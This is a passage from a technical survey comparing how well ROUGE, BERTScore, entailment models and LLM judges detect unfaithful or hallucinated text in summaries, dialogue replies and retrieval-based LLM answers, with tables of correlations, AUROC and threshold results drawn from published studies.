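On SummEval, BERTScore ranked a faithful summary above an unfaithful one 73% of the time, but four out of five of its verdicts on whether a summary was faithful were wrong. Two other scores in the study were right exactly 18.4% of the time, which suggests that they gave every summary the same verdict. Accuracy was probably this low because most SummEval summaries are faithful and the borrowed thresholds flagged nearly all of them as unfaithful. Giving every summary the opposite verdict would have been right 81.6% of the time.

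The MNBM row looks much better, but for a similarly bad reason. BLEU's AUROC there is no better than guessing, yet its accuracy is 89.8%, the same as three other scores in the study. If about nine in ten of these summaries are unfaithful, a rule that flags every summary would reach that accuracy without detecting anything. Accuracy therefore means little unless you know what share of the answers is faithful.

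Opitz also reports kappa, which corrects accuracy for chance agreement (0 is chance, 100 is perfect). With thresholds from other datasets, BERTScore reached 18.9 and BLEU 12.7. The best method, which generates questions and compares the answers, reached 40.7.

Thresholds worked far better when they came from the same dataset. When Opitz tuned on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest, average accuracy was 69.6% for BERTScore and 66.9% for BLEU. Thresholds from other datasets of the same general type, such as other collections of summaries, did no better than thresholds from datasets of mixed types, and BERTScore's accuracy fell to 50.8%. To get usable judgments from either score, a developer therefore needs people to label a sample of the system's own answers, and needs to choose the threshold again after changing the encoder, the length of the context or the unit of comparison.

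## Which metric agreed better with human judgements of summaries and dialogue?

In most studies of summaries and dialogue, BERTScore agreed with human judgements of faithfulness slightly better than ROUGE did, but neither agreed closely. Entailment models usually did better than both. Much of the advice about the two metrics is based on studies from 2020 to 2022, whose designs differ so much that a metric can look useful in one and useless in another.

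### Scores against a human-written summary

For their study of hallucination, Maynez and colleagues picked 500 BBC articles at random. Each article had five one-sentence summaries, one by the journalist and four by neural summarization systems. Three annotators read all 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked any words the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words.

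By this count, 73.1% to 79.3% of summaries contained a hallucination, depending on the system, as did 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. In this collection, the journalist's summary is the article's opening sentence, which often gives facts that the rest of the article leaves out, like the year in the London example. This makes it a poor reference for measuring faithfulness, but Maynez and colleagues computed ROUGE and BERTScore against it, as researchers usually did for summaries.

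The table shows each measure's agreement with the annotators as a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw scores. The last column uses a second round of judgements, in which annotators could consult Wikipedia or Google to decide whether a hallucinated summary was true.

| Measure | Compared the summary with | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
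| ROUGE-1 | Journalist's summary | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-2 | Journalist's summary | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| ROUGE-L | Journalist's summary | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| BERTScore | Journalist's summary | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | Article | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | Article | 0.431 | 0.264 |

ROUGE-1 and BERTScore agreed with human judgements about equally well, and the entailment score agreed better than either. The entailment score came from a BERT model trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. Part of its lead may come from using the article, which ROUGE and BERTScore did not use. But the question-answering measure also used the article, and it agreed least with the human judgements.

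Average scores were slightly better for comparing whole systems. Of the four systems, the one with the highest average ROUGE and BERTScore also had the highest share of faithful summaries (26.9%). But the one with the lowest ROUGE-1 and BERTScore had the second-highest share (24.7%).

Maynez and colleagues also used the entailment model to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5% but lowered average ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9, so a developer who chose summaries by ROUGE would have missed this improvement.

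### Scores against the source

The experiment in *FEQA* compared each summary sentence with the sentences of its article, which is closer to a grounding check. It used news summaries from two collections. Systems mostly copied in the CNN and Daily Mail collection, where only 7% to 23% of the three-word sequences in their summaries did not appear in the article. In the BBC collection, the figure was more than 91%. The researchers left out sentences that were exact copies or fragments of a source sentence, and crowd workers judged whether the rest were faithful.

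| Measure | CNN and Daily Mail (748 sentences) | BBC (286 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Entailment | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| FEQA | 0.32 | 0.26 |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how close a relationship is to a straight line. FEQA, the paper's own question-answering method, works much like QAGS. It was the only measure with a statistically significant correlation on the BBC summaries, so BERTScore's 0.10 there could be due to chance.

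In one BBC example, BERTScore gave a pair of sentences too high a score, 83%. The source sentence was about the black poplar, one of the rarest native trees in the UK, while the summary sentence was about Northern Ireland's trees appearing in a Welsh trust's list of the year's best trees. The score was apparently high because both sentences are about notable trees in the UK.

ROUGE scored against the human summary did about as well as ROUGE scored against the article, with ROUGE-1 correlations of 0.15 for CNN and the Daily Mail and 0.05 for the BBC. Changing the reference to the source is therefore not enough by itself. The poor result for entailment conflicts with the correlation of 0.431 that Maynez and colleagues found. *FEQA* used an older entailment model that was not built on BERT, so how well entailment performs depends on the model used.

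Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, reported the result that most favours BERTScore. They took 250 articles from the BBC collection and 250 from the CNN and Daily Mail collection, and had three crowd workers judge every sentence of 2,250 machine summaries. At least one error appeared in 92% of the BBC summaries and 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries.

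CNN and Daily Mail summaries copy more and contain fewer errors than BBC summaries. When researchers pool these collections, any metric that rewards copying will correlate with faithfulness, even if it cannot distinguish faithful BBC summaries from unfaithful ones. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the average differences between collections and between systems before comparing scores with human judgements.

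| Measure | Compared the summary with | Both collections | CNN and Daily Mail | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Human summary | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-2 | Human summary | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | Human summary | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore precision | Article | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore recall | Article | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore F1 | Article | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
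| FactCC (entailment) | Article | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| QAGS (question answering) | Article | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA (question answering) | Article | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

BERTScore precision has the highest Pearson correlation with human judgements over both collections, but FactCC has the higher Spearman correlation, at 0.30 to 0.24. BERTScore precision also correlates better than recall, as expected with a long source. ROUGE was measured against the human summary and BERTScore against the article, so the table cannot separate the effect of the metric from the effect of the reference. A correlation of 0.27 is also weak, since it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the judgements.

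FEQA, which performed best in its own paper, does not correlate with human judgements here. Differences in the summaries and the removal of system averages may both have contributed to this reversal, which is a reason to distrust any ranking of metrics based on one dataset.

### Which errors the scores picked up

Pagnoni and colleagues also asked the crowd workers to classify each error. Their examples are summaries of a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US drug regulator approved in 2019:

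- An error inside a statement gets the action, a participant or a circumstance wrong. One summary has the regulator rejecting the vaccine, and another dates the approval to 2014.
- An error between statements is a pronoun with the wrong referent or a false link, such as events in the wrong order.
- An unverifiable statement adds information that the article lacks, or is too ungrammatical to check. One summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine.

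The researchers left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlation to see which errors each metric responded to. A large drop meant that much of the metric's agreement with human judgements came from that group.

BERTScore's correlation with human judgements came mostly from unverifiable statements, and it had little correlation with errors inside a statement. ROUGE-L also did best on unverifiable statements, but its correlation with errors inside a statement was negative. FactCC was the best metric for errors inside a statement. This fits the heater answers, where ROUGE and BERTScore change more with Answer D's added claim than with Answer B's wrong month.

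### Dialogue

In dialogue research, a system receives a short text, such as a Wikipedia passage, that it must use in its reply. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, collected about 12,000 replies from four systems, each trained on three sets of conversations. Three annotators labelled every reply as fully supported by the text, not fully supported, or generic ("Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic"). About 70% were not fully supported. The researchers used the text as the reference for every metric because human replies in these conversations also often included information that wasn't in it.

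Supported replies had a higher median score than unsupported ones on both ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Generic replies had a lower median than unsupported ones. A grounding check with a threshold that caught many hallucinations would therefore also flag many generic replies that honestly admit ignorance.

Dziri and colleagues then divided the replies by how much they copied, measured by the average length of the word sequences taken from the source. On every metric they tested, unsupported replies that copied heavily scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased. Answers A and B show the same ordering, which here holds across thousands of machine-written replies. Q², a metric designed for dialogue (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, *Q²*, 2021), best separated supported from unsupported paraphrases. It works like QAGS but uses an entailment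 model to compare the answers.

Source length also made a large difference. The source texts averaged 27 words in one set of conversations, and 215 and 271 in the other two. With the longer sources, supported and unsupported replies received nearly identical scores. The sets also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the only cause.

BERTScore had a different problem on a related task, summarizing several people's answers to an online question. In *Improving Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization by Controlling Confounding Effect of Irrelevant Sentences* (Ghoshal, Einolghozati and colleagues, 2022), every model tested had a BERTScore F1 above 95 out of 100, which left almost no room to tell the models apart.

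### Eleven datasets on one scale

The broadest comparison is *TRUE*, which ran 12 metrics on 11 datasets with the source text as the reference. Five datasets contain news summaries, including those from Maynez et al. and Pagnoni et al. Three contain dialogue replies, two contain claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and one is PAWS, the set of sentence pairs with swapped words. *TRUE* uses BERTScore precision rather than recall or F1 because precision did better in early tests.

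The researchers reported AUROC for each dataset. In the table below, each task's row is the plain average of its datasets. Token F1 is close to ROUGE-1 F1. The entailment model is T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter language model that they trained further on entailment examples, and the question-answering method is a larger version of Q².

| Task | ROUGE-L | Token F1 | BERTScore precision | Entailment | Q² |
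|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (5 datasets) | 0.633 | 0.597 | 0.686 | 0.827 | 0.779 |
| Dialogue (3) | 0.748 | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.822 |
| Swapped words (1) | 0.822 | 0.511 | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.897 |
| **Average of these nine** | **0.692** | **0.638** | **0.714** | **0.815** | **0.807** |
| Claims against Wikipedia (2) | 0.549 | 0.566 | 0.629 | 0.908 | 0.849 |

The published average leaves out the two Wikipedia datasets because another metric in the comparison had trained on some of the same material.

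BERTScore's lead over ROUGE-L is about a fifth of the entailment model's lead over BERTScore, and it depends on the encoder. BERTScore averaged 0.714 with DeBERTa-xl-MNLI, which had already been trained on entailment data. With RoBERTa-large, it averaged 0.701, only 0.009 above ROUGE-L.

BERTScore did better than ROUGE-L on news summaries and claims. The two were level on dialogue, and ROUGE-L did better on swapped words. Averaging the scores of Q² and two entailment methods gave 0.860, better than any single metric, so these methods make partly different mistakes.

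*TRUE* also measured how much the grounded and ungrounded texts in each dataset overlapped with their sources. The next table gives the average ROUGE-L for each group and the AUROC of the two metrics.

| Dataset | ROUGE-L, grounded | ROUGE-L, ungrounded | AUROC, ROUGE-L | AUROC, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK (both news collections) | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.801 | 0.843 |
| SummEval (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.181 | 0.141 | 0.688 | 0.772 |
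| QAGS (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.215 | 0.170 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| QAGS (BBC) | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.529 | 0.495 |
| MNBM (BBC) | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.475 | 0.628 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 0.465 | 0.159 | 0.864 | 0.879 |
| Q² (dialogue) | 0.228 | 0.169 | 0.668 | 0.700 |
| DialFact (dialogue) | 0.302 | 0.200 | 0.712 | 0.642 |
| PAWS (swapped words) | 0.832 | 0.734 | 0.822 | 0.775 |
| FEVER (claims) | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.499 | 0.633 |
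| VitaminC (claims) | 0.314 | 0.270 | 0.599 | 0.625 |

ROUGE-L can detect unfaithful texts only when they share fewer words with the source than faithful ones do. On the two BBC datasets and FEVER, faithful and unfaithful texts overlap with their sources almost equally, so ROUGE-L does no better than guessing. BERTScore does somewhat better than guessing on two of these three datasets, but not on the BBC part of QAGS.

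Dialogue looks easy in this table mainly because of BEGIN, the only dataset where token F1 and ROUGE-L both passed 0.85. BEGIN is an early release of the data from Dziri and colleagues, containing only replies based on Wikipedia passages averaging 23 tokens. In the full version, which has longer sources, supported and unsupported replies scored nearly the same. A developer whose system retrieves several paragraphs should expect results closer to those on the full version.

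Word order explains the PAWS result. Swapping words leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so token F1 averages 0.938 for true paraphrases and 0.934 for false ones, with an AUROC of 0.511. ROUGE-L also depends on word order, which helps it here. In the original BERTScore paper, ROUGE-L was close to guessing on scrambled pairs, but *TRUE* uses only the PAWS pairs from Wikipedia.

Errors in the human labels limit how well any metric can score. When the researchers rechecked 100 random examples, 10 had the wrong label. Of 80 examples where the three best metrics all disagreed with the human label, the label was wrong in 35.

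### When every sentence comes from the source

A summary can mislead even if it copies every sentence. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had assembled by copying sentences or parts of sentences from 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Two annotators checked each summary, and 30.3% had at least one of five problems:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
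|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar phrase refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A pronoun or similar phrase has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A linking word or fragment makes a false connection | 1.1% |
| A linking word or fragment lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

One article reports that most climbers fail to reach the top of Mount Everest, that they leave thousands of pounds of trash behind, and that an Indian army team therefore plans to collect some of it. A summary copied the sentence about failed climbs, left out the trash, and then copied the sentence about the army team, which begins "That's why". As a result, the team seems to be going because climbers fail.

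Only the wrong referents and the false connections are clearly unfaithful under the definition used for a grounding check. The other problems leave the reader unsure of the meaning or give a slanted impression. ROUGE-1 precision against the article cannot detect any of the five problems, because it is always 1.00 for copied text.

BERTScore precision had a correlation of 0.37 with the number of problems, while ROUGE-2 F1, apparently computed against the human summary, had a correlation of −0.04. A positive correlation here means that lower scores went with more problems. BERTScore beat the four other existing metrics, including two based on entailment, but its correlation with wrong referents, the more common of the clear failures, was only 0.08.

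Some of the 0.37 may come from where the copied sentences appeared in the article. Summaries drawn from the middle of an article tended to have more problems, and BERTScore cuts off long articles, so sentences from late in an article may have lost their exact matches. The study did not test this explanation. A checker built to look for stray pronouns, broken links and shifts in sentiment reached 0.54.

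### Why the studies disagree

On the FRANK summaries, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.13 with human judgements in Pagnoni and colleagues' study and an AUROC of 0.801 in *TRUE*. Pagnoni and colleagues used ROUGE to compare each summary with a human-written one, while *TRUE* compared it with the article. Only the first study controlled for differences between the two news collections.

Most of ROUGE-L's AUROC of 0.801 and BERTScore's 0.843 on the full FRANK data could come from telling the pooled collections apart. By a rough calculation, a metric that gave every CNN or Daily Mail summary a 1 and every BBC summary a 0 would reach about 0.77, because 57% of the first group and 8% of the second were free of errors. On the QAGS summaries, where *TRUE* kept the collections separate, ROUGE-L reached only 0.671 on one and 0.529 on the other.

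How freely the systems reworded their sources matters for the same reason. Where systems mostly copied, a drop in overlap often meant that a system had made something up, and both metrics had some success. In the BBC summaries nearly every phrase was new, so low overlap was a poor sign of invention. Settings also affect the results, and Koto and colleagues showed that matching sentence by sentence improved both metrics on the summaries from Maynez and colleagues.

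Correlations from different studies are also hard to compare, because they depend on the share of faithful texts. Suppose a metric's scores follow a bell curve in each group, and faithful texts score one standard deviation higher on average. The AUROC is 0.76 whatever the share of faithful texts, but the correlation with the yes-or-no labels is 0.45 if half the texts are faithful and only 0.29 if one in ten is. The share also depends on the rule for counting a text as faithful. *TRUE* took a majority vote of the annotators on whether a summary contained any hallucination, and by that rule only 10.2% of the summaries from Maynez and colleagues are faithful.

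The summaries and replies in these studies came from systems that predate current LLMs, including GPT-2, T5-base, BART and older networks without general pretraining. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) pooled nine labelled datasets and grouped the summaries by the type of system that wrote them. The performance of nine recent metrics, including some based on ChatGPT, varied substantially between groups. Pagnoni and colleagues had found a similar difference on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where entailment metrics and QAGS did significantly better on summaries from the older networks than on those from pretrained models. BERTScore's small lead over ROUGE may likewise not hold for text from a current LLM.

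## How well do the two metrics find hallucinations in LLM answers?

On answers written by LLMs, BERTScore loses the small lead over ROUGE that it had on older summaries and dialogue. In the study closest to a grounding check, plain word overlap did much better than BERTScore. Many of the other studies compare each answer with a short reference answer, so they measure correctness instead of faithfulness.

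### Answers scored against their passage

Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, tested four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2) on questions about Wikipedia. To measure correctness, annotators compared 1,200 answers with short human-written reference answers. To measure faithfulness, the researchers gave the models the passage known to contain the answer, and annotators marked whether it supported the model's answer fully, partially or not at all. They dropped the cases where the passage turned out to be irrelevant, which left 544 answers. Only the fully supported answers, 85.3% of the 544, counted as faithful.

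The table gives Spearman correlations with the human judgements.

| Score | Correctness, against the reference answer | Faithfulness, against the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Token precision | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Token recall | 0.60 | −0.14 |
| Token F1 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.39 | −0.17 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 | 0.55 |

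Token precision, which is almost the same as ROUGE-1 precision, agreed with human judgments about twice as well as BERTScore precision did, and nearly as well as GPT-4 did. Recall was the best overlap score for correctness but was useless for faithfulness, where the reference is a long passage.

The correlation of 0.50 is better than it looks, because so few of the answers were unfaithful. If a share p of the answers is faithful and a score never gives two answers the same value, then:

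Spearman correlation = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(3 × p × (1 − p))

With p = 0.853, even a perfect ranking reaches only 0.61. The 0.23 for BERTScore precision corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69, and the 0.50 for token precision to roughly 0.9. (The second figure is approximate because many answers tie at a precision of 1.)

One reason for the gap may be that some hallucinations were very short. Asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils, Flan-T5 answered "1835", although the passage explains that pencils never contained lead. If "1835" isn't in the passage, the answer's token precision is zero. BERTScore would match it with the most similar token in the passage, perhaps another year, and give it a fairly high score. Paraphrasing probably also did little to lower the token precision of faithful answers, since a model answering from a passage tends to reuse its words.

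Partially supported answers were harder to catch because they mostly followed the passage and changed a detail. For example, one passage gives dragonflies' average cruising speed as about 9.9 miles per hour, but GPT-3.5 wrote "about 10-15 miles per hour". In a long answer, one such change barely changes either score.

The result is based on about 80 unfaithful answers from models that are now old and were given only relevant passages. With several retrieved passages in the prompt, more words would match by chance.

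Token precision is also higher when an answer copies the context's wording. On one dataset, Flan-T5 averaged 94.0% and GPT-3.5 averaged 65.5%, and the researchers concluded that GPT-3.5 was less faithful. Some of that difference may come from style, since paraphrasing also lowers precision.

When the researchers allowed the models to reply "I don't know", Llama-2 did so for more than half of the questions, even when given the right passage. A threshold would often flag these refusals as hallucinations, as it would the generic replies in the dialogue study.

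### Citations and statements

AI search engines cite sources for the statements in their answers, and checking whether a cited page supports a statement is a kind of grounding check. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024; not the group that created BERTScore) used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from services such as Bing Chat. Annotators had marked each citation as giving full, partial or no support. Because the cited pages often ran to thousands of words, the researchers cut them into chunks of at most 150 words and scored each statement against the chunks.

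They tested BERTScore precision but not ROUGE. The table gives the AUROC for telling each pair of support levels apart.

| Score | Full or none | Full or partial | Partial or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.916 | 0.759 | 0.787 |
| AutoAIS (entailment model) | 0.926 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.578 | 0.528 | 0.555 |

BERTScore nearly matched the entailment model at telling full support from none, probably largely because a chunk that gives no support may be about a different topic. A grounding check more often has to tell full from partial support, because the retrieved context is usually on the right subject and the answer adds or changes a detail. For example, one statement in the data said that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania, but the citation supported only the claim about humidity. When the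 task was to tell full from partial support, BERTScore's AUROC fell to 0.759, while the entailment model's was 0.823.

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of eight automatic scores that include word overlap and BERTScore, also distinguishes finding a relevant passage from judging whether a passage supports a sentence. Researchers often conflate these two abilities.

GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing here. In Adlakha and colleagues' study, its correlation with human judgements of faithfulness was 0.24, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4. Replacing BERTScore with an LLM judge therefore helps only if the judge is good enough.

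### Answers scored against a short reference

Researchers who develop hallucination detectors need a large set of answers labelled as right or wrong. To avoid paying annotators, many compare each answer with a short reference answer and label it a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score falls below a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this practice on answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B generated without retrieved context.

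Three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers. The researchers compared their verdicts with those of ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and of an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. ROUGE's hallucination flags had a precision of 0.401 and a recall of 0.957, and the judge's had 0.736 and 0.957. (One passage in the paper credits ROUGE with high precision, but the abstract and the table of results agree that its precision was low.) These figures fit a sample of 70 hallucinations and 130 correct answers:

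| | Answers flagged | Hallucinations caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 167 | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 91 | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 |

The researchers write that they chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted, but this can't be true of all 200. If it were, exactly one of the two would have flagged each hallucination, and their recalls would add up to 1 instead of 1.91. Still, the sample contains many conflicts, which probably makes ROUGE look worse than it would on randomly chosen answers.

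Most of ROUGE's false alarms came from answer length. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", which matches one of the answer's 12 tokens, so recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and F1 is 0.15. With a one-word reference, a correct answer of n words has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), which falls below 0.3 once the answer reaches six words. A 100-word answer can't reach 0.3 unless the reference has at least 18 words, however accurate the answer is.

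Short wrong answers can pass for the same reason. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the answer is "23 episodes", one of two words matches and F1 is 0.5.

When the prompt included no example answers, the length of Mistral's answers alone predicted ROUGE's verdicts with an average AUROC of 0.908, compared with only 0.644 for the judge's verdicts. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, but ROUGE made the link between length and error look much stronger than it was.

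This can mislead research on detectors. One simple detector uses perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model gave its own words. On Mistral's answers to one set of questions, the detector's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE's labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The paper reports a drop of 45.9%, dividing the difference by the lower figure. Relative to 0.852, the drop is 31%.

ROUGE classified answers poorly but ranked them better than BERTScore did. The table shows each score's AUROC against the judge's labels, averaged over three question sets.

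| Model | Example answers in the prompt | ROUGE | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.878 | 0.769 |
| Llama | Five | 0.921 | 0.848 |
| Mistral | None | 0.825 | 0.730 |
| Mistral | Five | 0.878 | 0.770 |

Both scores did better when the prompt included five examples, probably because the models then copied the short format of the reference answers. A different threshold could therefore remove many of ROUGE's false alarms. These AUROCs measure agreement with the judge's verdicts, and about a quarter of the judge's flags were wrong in the human study.

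In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tuned the thresholds. They collected 900 answers from three small models, again without retrieval, and a person labelled each as factually correct or not, looking up facts where the reference answer wasn't enough. They chose each threshold using two thirds of a model's answers and tested it on the remaining third.

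| | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen thresholds | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.84 to 0.85 |
| Hallucinations missed | 195 of 401 (49%) | 123 of 401 (31%) |
| Correct answers flagged | 63 of 499 (13%) | 146 of 499 (29%) |
| Kappa with the human labels | 0.35 to 0.47 | 0.32 to 0.49 |

ROUGE and BERTScore were each wrong on nearly three answers in ten. ROUGE missed more hallucinations, while BERTScore produced more false alarms. Agreement between two human annotators was a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement.

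With a threshold of 0.3, ROUGE flagged most of the correct answers in *The Illusion of Progress*. Here, with thresholds of 0.03 to 0.07, it missed about half of the hallucinations. At 0.03, if the reference is a single word, a 65-word answer passes as long as it contains that word, whatever else it says.

Valjakka and colleagues also tested an entailment model, which flagged 468 of the 499 correct answers as hallucinations. A reference of a few words can't entail the extra details in a longer answer, even when those details are true. LLM judges made the same mistake when the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 correct answers with that prompt, compared with 76 when the prompt asked for factual correctness. The first prompt would suit a grounding check, where a true but unsupported detail is still a fault.

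### Catching 95% of hallucinations

A developer in a field such as medicine may want to catch nearly every hallucination and accept some false alarms. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how many false alarms this would produce when software compares answers with their source documents. Sinha scored several hundred known hallucinations from each of several datasets, set the threshold to flag 95% of them, and counted how many faithful answers the same threshold flagged.

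The score was the average of three parts, each of which rises as support falls:

- One part compares a single embedding of the whole answer with an embedding of each document.
- Another uses an entailment model to find the answer sentence with the weakest support.
- The token part is the share of the answer's content words whose best match in the documents has a similarity below 0.3.

| Dataset | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
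|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio (biographies by GPT-3) | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth (answers and summaries by six LLMs) | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval (answers by ChatGPT) | 94.5% | 100% |

Flagging 95% of answers at random would also flag 95% of the faithful ones, so the score was little better than chance on RAGTruth and no better than chance on HaluEval. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 faithful answers, and its margin of error runs from 77% to 95%. The perfect result on Natural Questions resembles BERTScore's good result on citations that gave no support. An answer to a different question is easy to spot because it is about a different topic.

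On HaluEval, even when Sinha aimed to catch only 80% of hallucinations, the score flagged 90% of the faithful answers, so faithful answers were more likely to be flagged than hallucinated ones. Length could be part of the reason. *The Illusion of Progress* found that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones, and a longer answer contains more material that resembles the document.

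Each part also failed on HaluEval when used alone. The embedding and entailment parts flagged every faithful answer, and the token part flagged 98% of them. The entailment part's failure conflicts with *TRUE*, where a much larger entailment model clearly beat ROUGE and BERTScore. Combining two entailment models reduced the false alarm rate to 57%.

Sinha did not test BERTScore. The token part of Sinha's score is the closest to it, since both use each answer token's best match in the source. But BERTScore precision averages those similarities, while the token part only checks whether each is below 0.3. In the invented-injury example, "child" had a made-up similarity of 0.4 to its best match in the heater passage. The token part would count "child" as fully supported, while BERTScore precision would score it 0.4 out of 1. BERTScore may therefore do somewhat better than the token part, so the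 98% is only indirect evidence about it.

GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge on HaluEval, caught 67% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers. Sinha estimates that embeddings would flag about 78% of faithful answers if they caught the same share of hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini still missed a third of the hallucinations, which is too many to support Sinha's conclusion that reasoning can solve the task. Newer trained judges do better, and the best one in *SIRIN* (2026), a detection toolkit, reaches AUROCs of 0.918 to 0.935.

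Sinha's explanation for the differences between datasets is weaker than the results themselves. The paper argues that older models such as GPT-3 make crude errors that embeddings can detect, while newer ones make plausible errors that embeddings can't. As evidence, it describes the scores on WikiBio as reversed, with hallucinations scoring higher than faithful answers. But its own averages show the same direction on both datasets:

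| Dataset | Average score, hallucinated | Average score, faithful |
|---|---|---|
| WikiBio | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| HaluEval | 0.332 | 0.302 |

Hallucinations should score higher than faithful texts on both metrics, because a high score means weak support, but the size of the gap differs between the metrics. WikiBio is also a poor basis for comparison because 92% of its 238 texts are hallucinated. Only about 19 are faithful, so the 50% false-alarm rate is based on very few cases, and a program that flagged everything would be right 92% of the time.

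### Recent studies of retrieval systems

Several 2026 studies report ROUGE or BERTScore for systems that answer from documents. Most compare the answers with human-written references, so their scores measure correctness more than grounding.

*MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusion of a medical meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, once from the true evidence and once from evidence that the researchers had negated. BERTScore F1 ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with the true evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with the negated evidence. Four of the six model set-ups scored slightly higher with the negated evidence. A conclusion that follows negated evidence is faithful to its context but medically wrong, so BERTScore failed to detect incorrect answers here. A grounding check would face a similar problem if a model read the true evidence and reversed it.

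*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) compared answers to biomedical questions with and without retrieved documents. The best form of retrieval changed BERTScore by less than 0.7 points out of 100. ROUGE changed more, and rose most on one set of expert questions whose answers came from a matching collection of papers. The small change in BERTScore could mean that retrieval hardly improved the answers, or that the scores were too close together to show an improvement.

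A comparison of two models on clinical records, in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction* (2026), shows how far ROUGE can stray from human judgement even when it averages over many answers:

| Model | Judged correct by people | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 76% | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
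| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

People found the two models almost equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.15 higher. Nearly all of that lead came from recall, because its answers covered more of the reference text. Flan-T5 had higher precision.

Word matching did better in Brabant's *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026). Two evaluators rated 96 answers from a telecoms company's French-language system from 1 to 5. METEOR, an older word-matching score, correlated surprisingly well with their ratings when it compared answers with the reference answers. Metrics that checked only whether the retrieved passages supported an answer correlated weakly. Brabant expected this because the evaluators were rating accuracy and relevance, and these metrics did not use the reference answer.

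Brabant also explains why a good correlation on a single system can mislead. A metric that measured only how hard each question is would correlate with the ratings, because easy questions tend to get better answers. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for comparing them.

Other studies use the same kinds of scores without a reference, for example by having the model answer several times and treating disagreement between its answers as a sign of hallucination. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes two scores that appear to work this way. On RAGTruth answers with Qwen3-8B, the word-overlap score had an AUROC of 0.559 and the BERTScore version 0.540, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A model can repeat the same unsupported claim every time, so agreement between its answers doesn't show that the retrieved context supports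 them.

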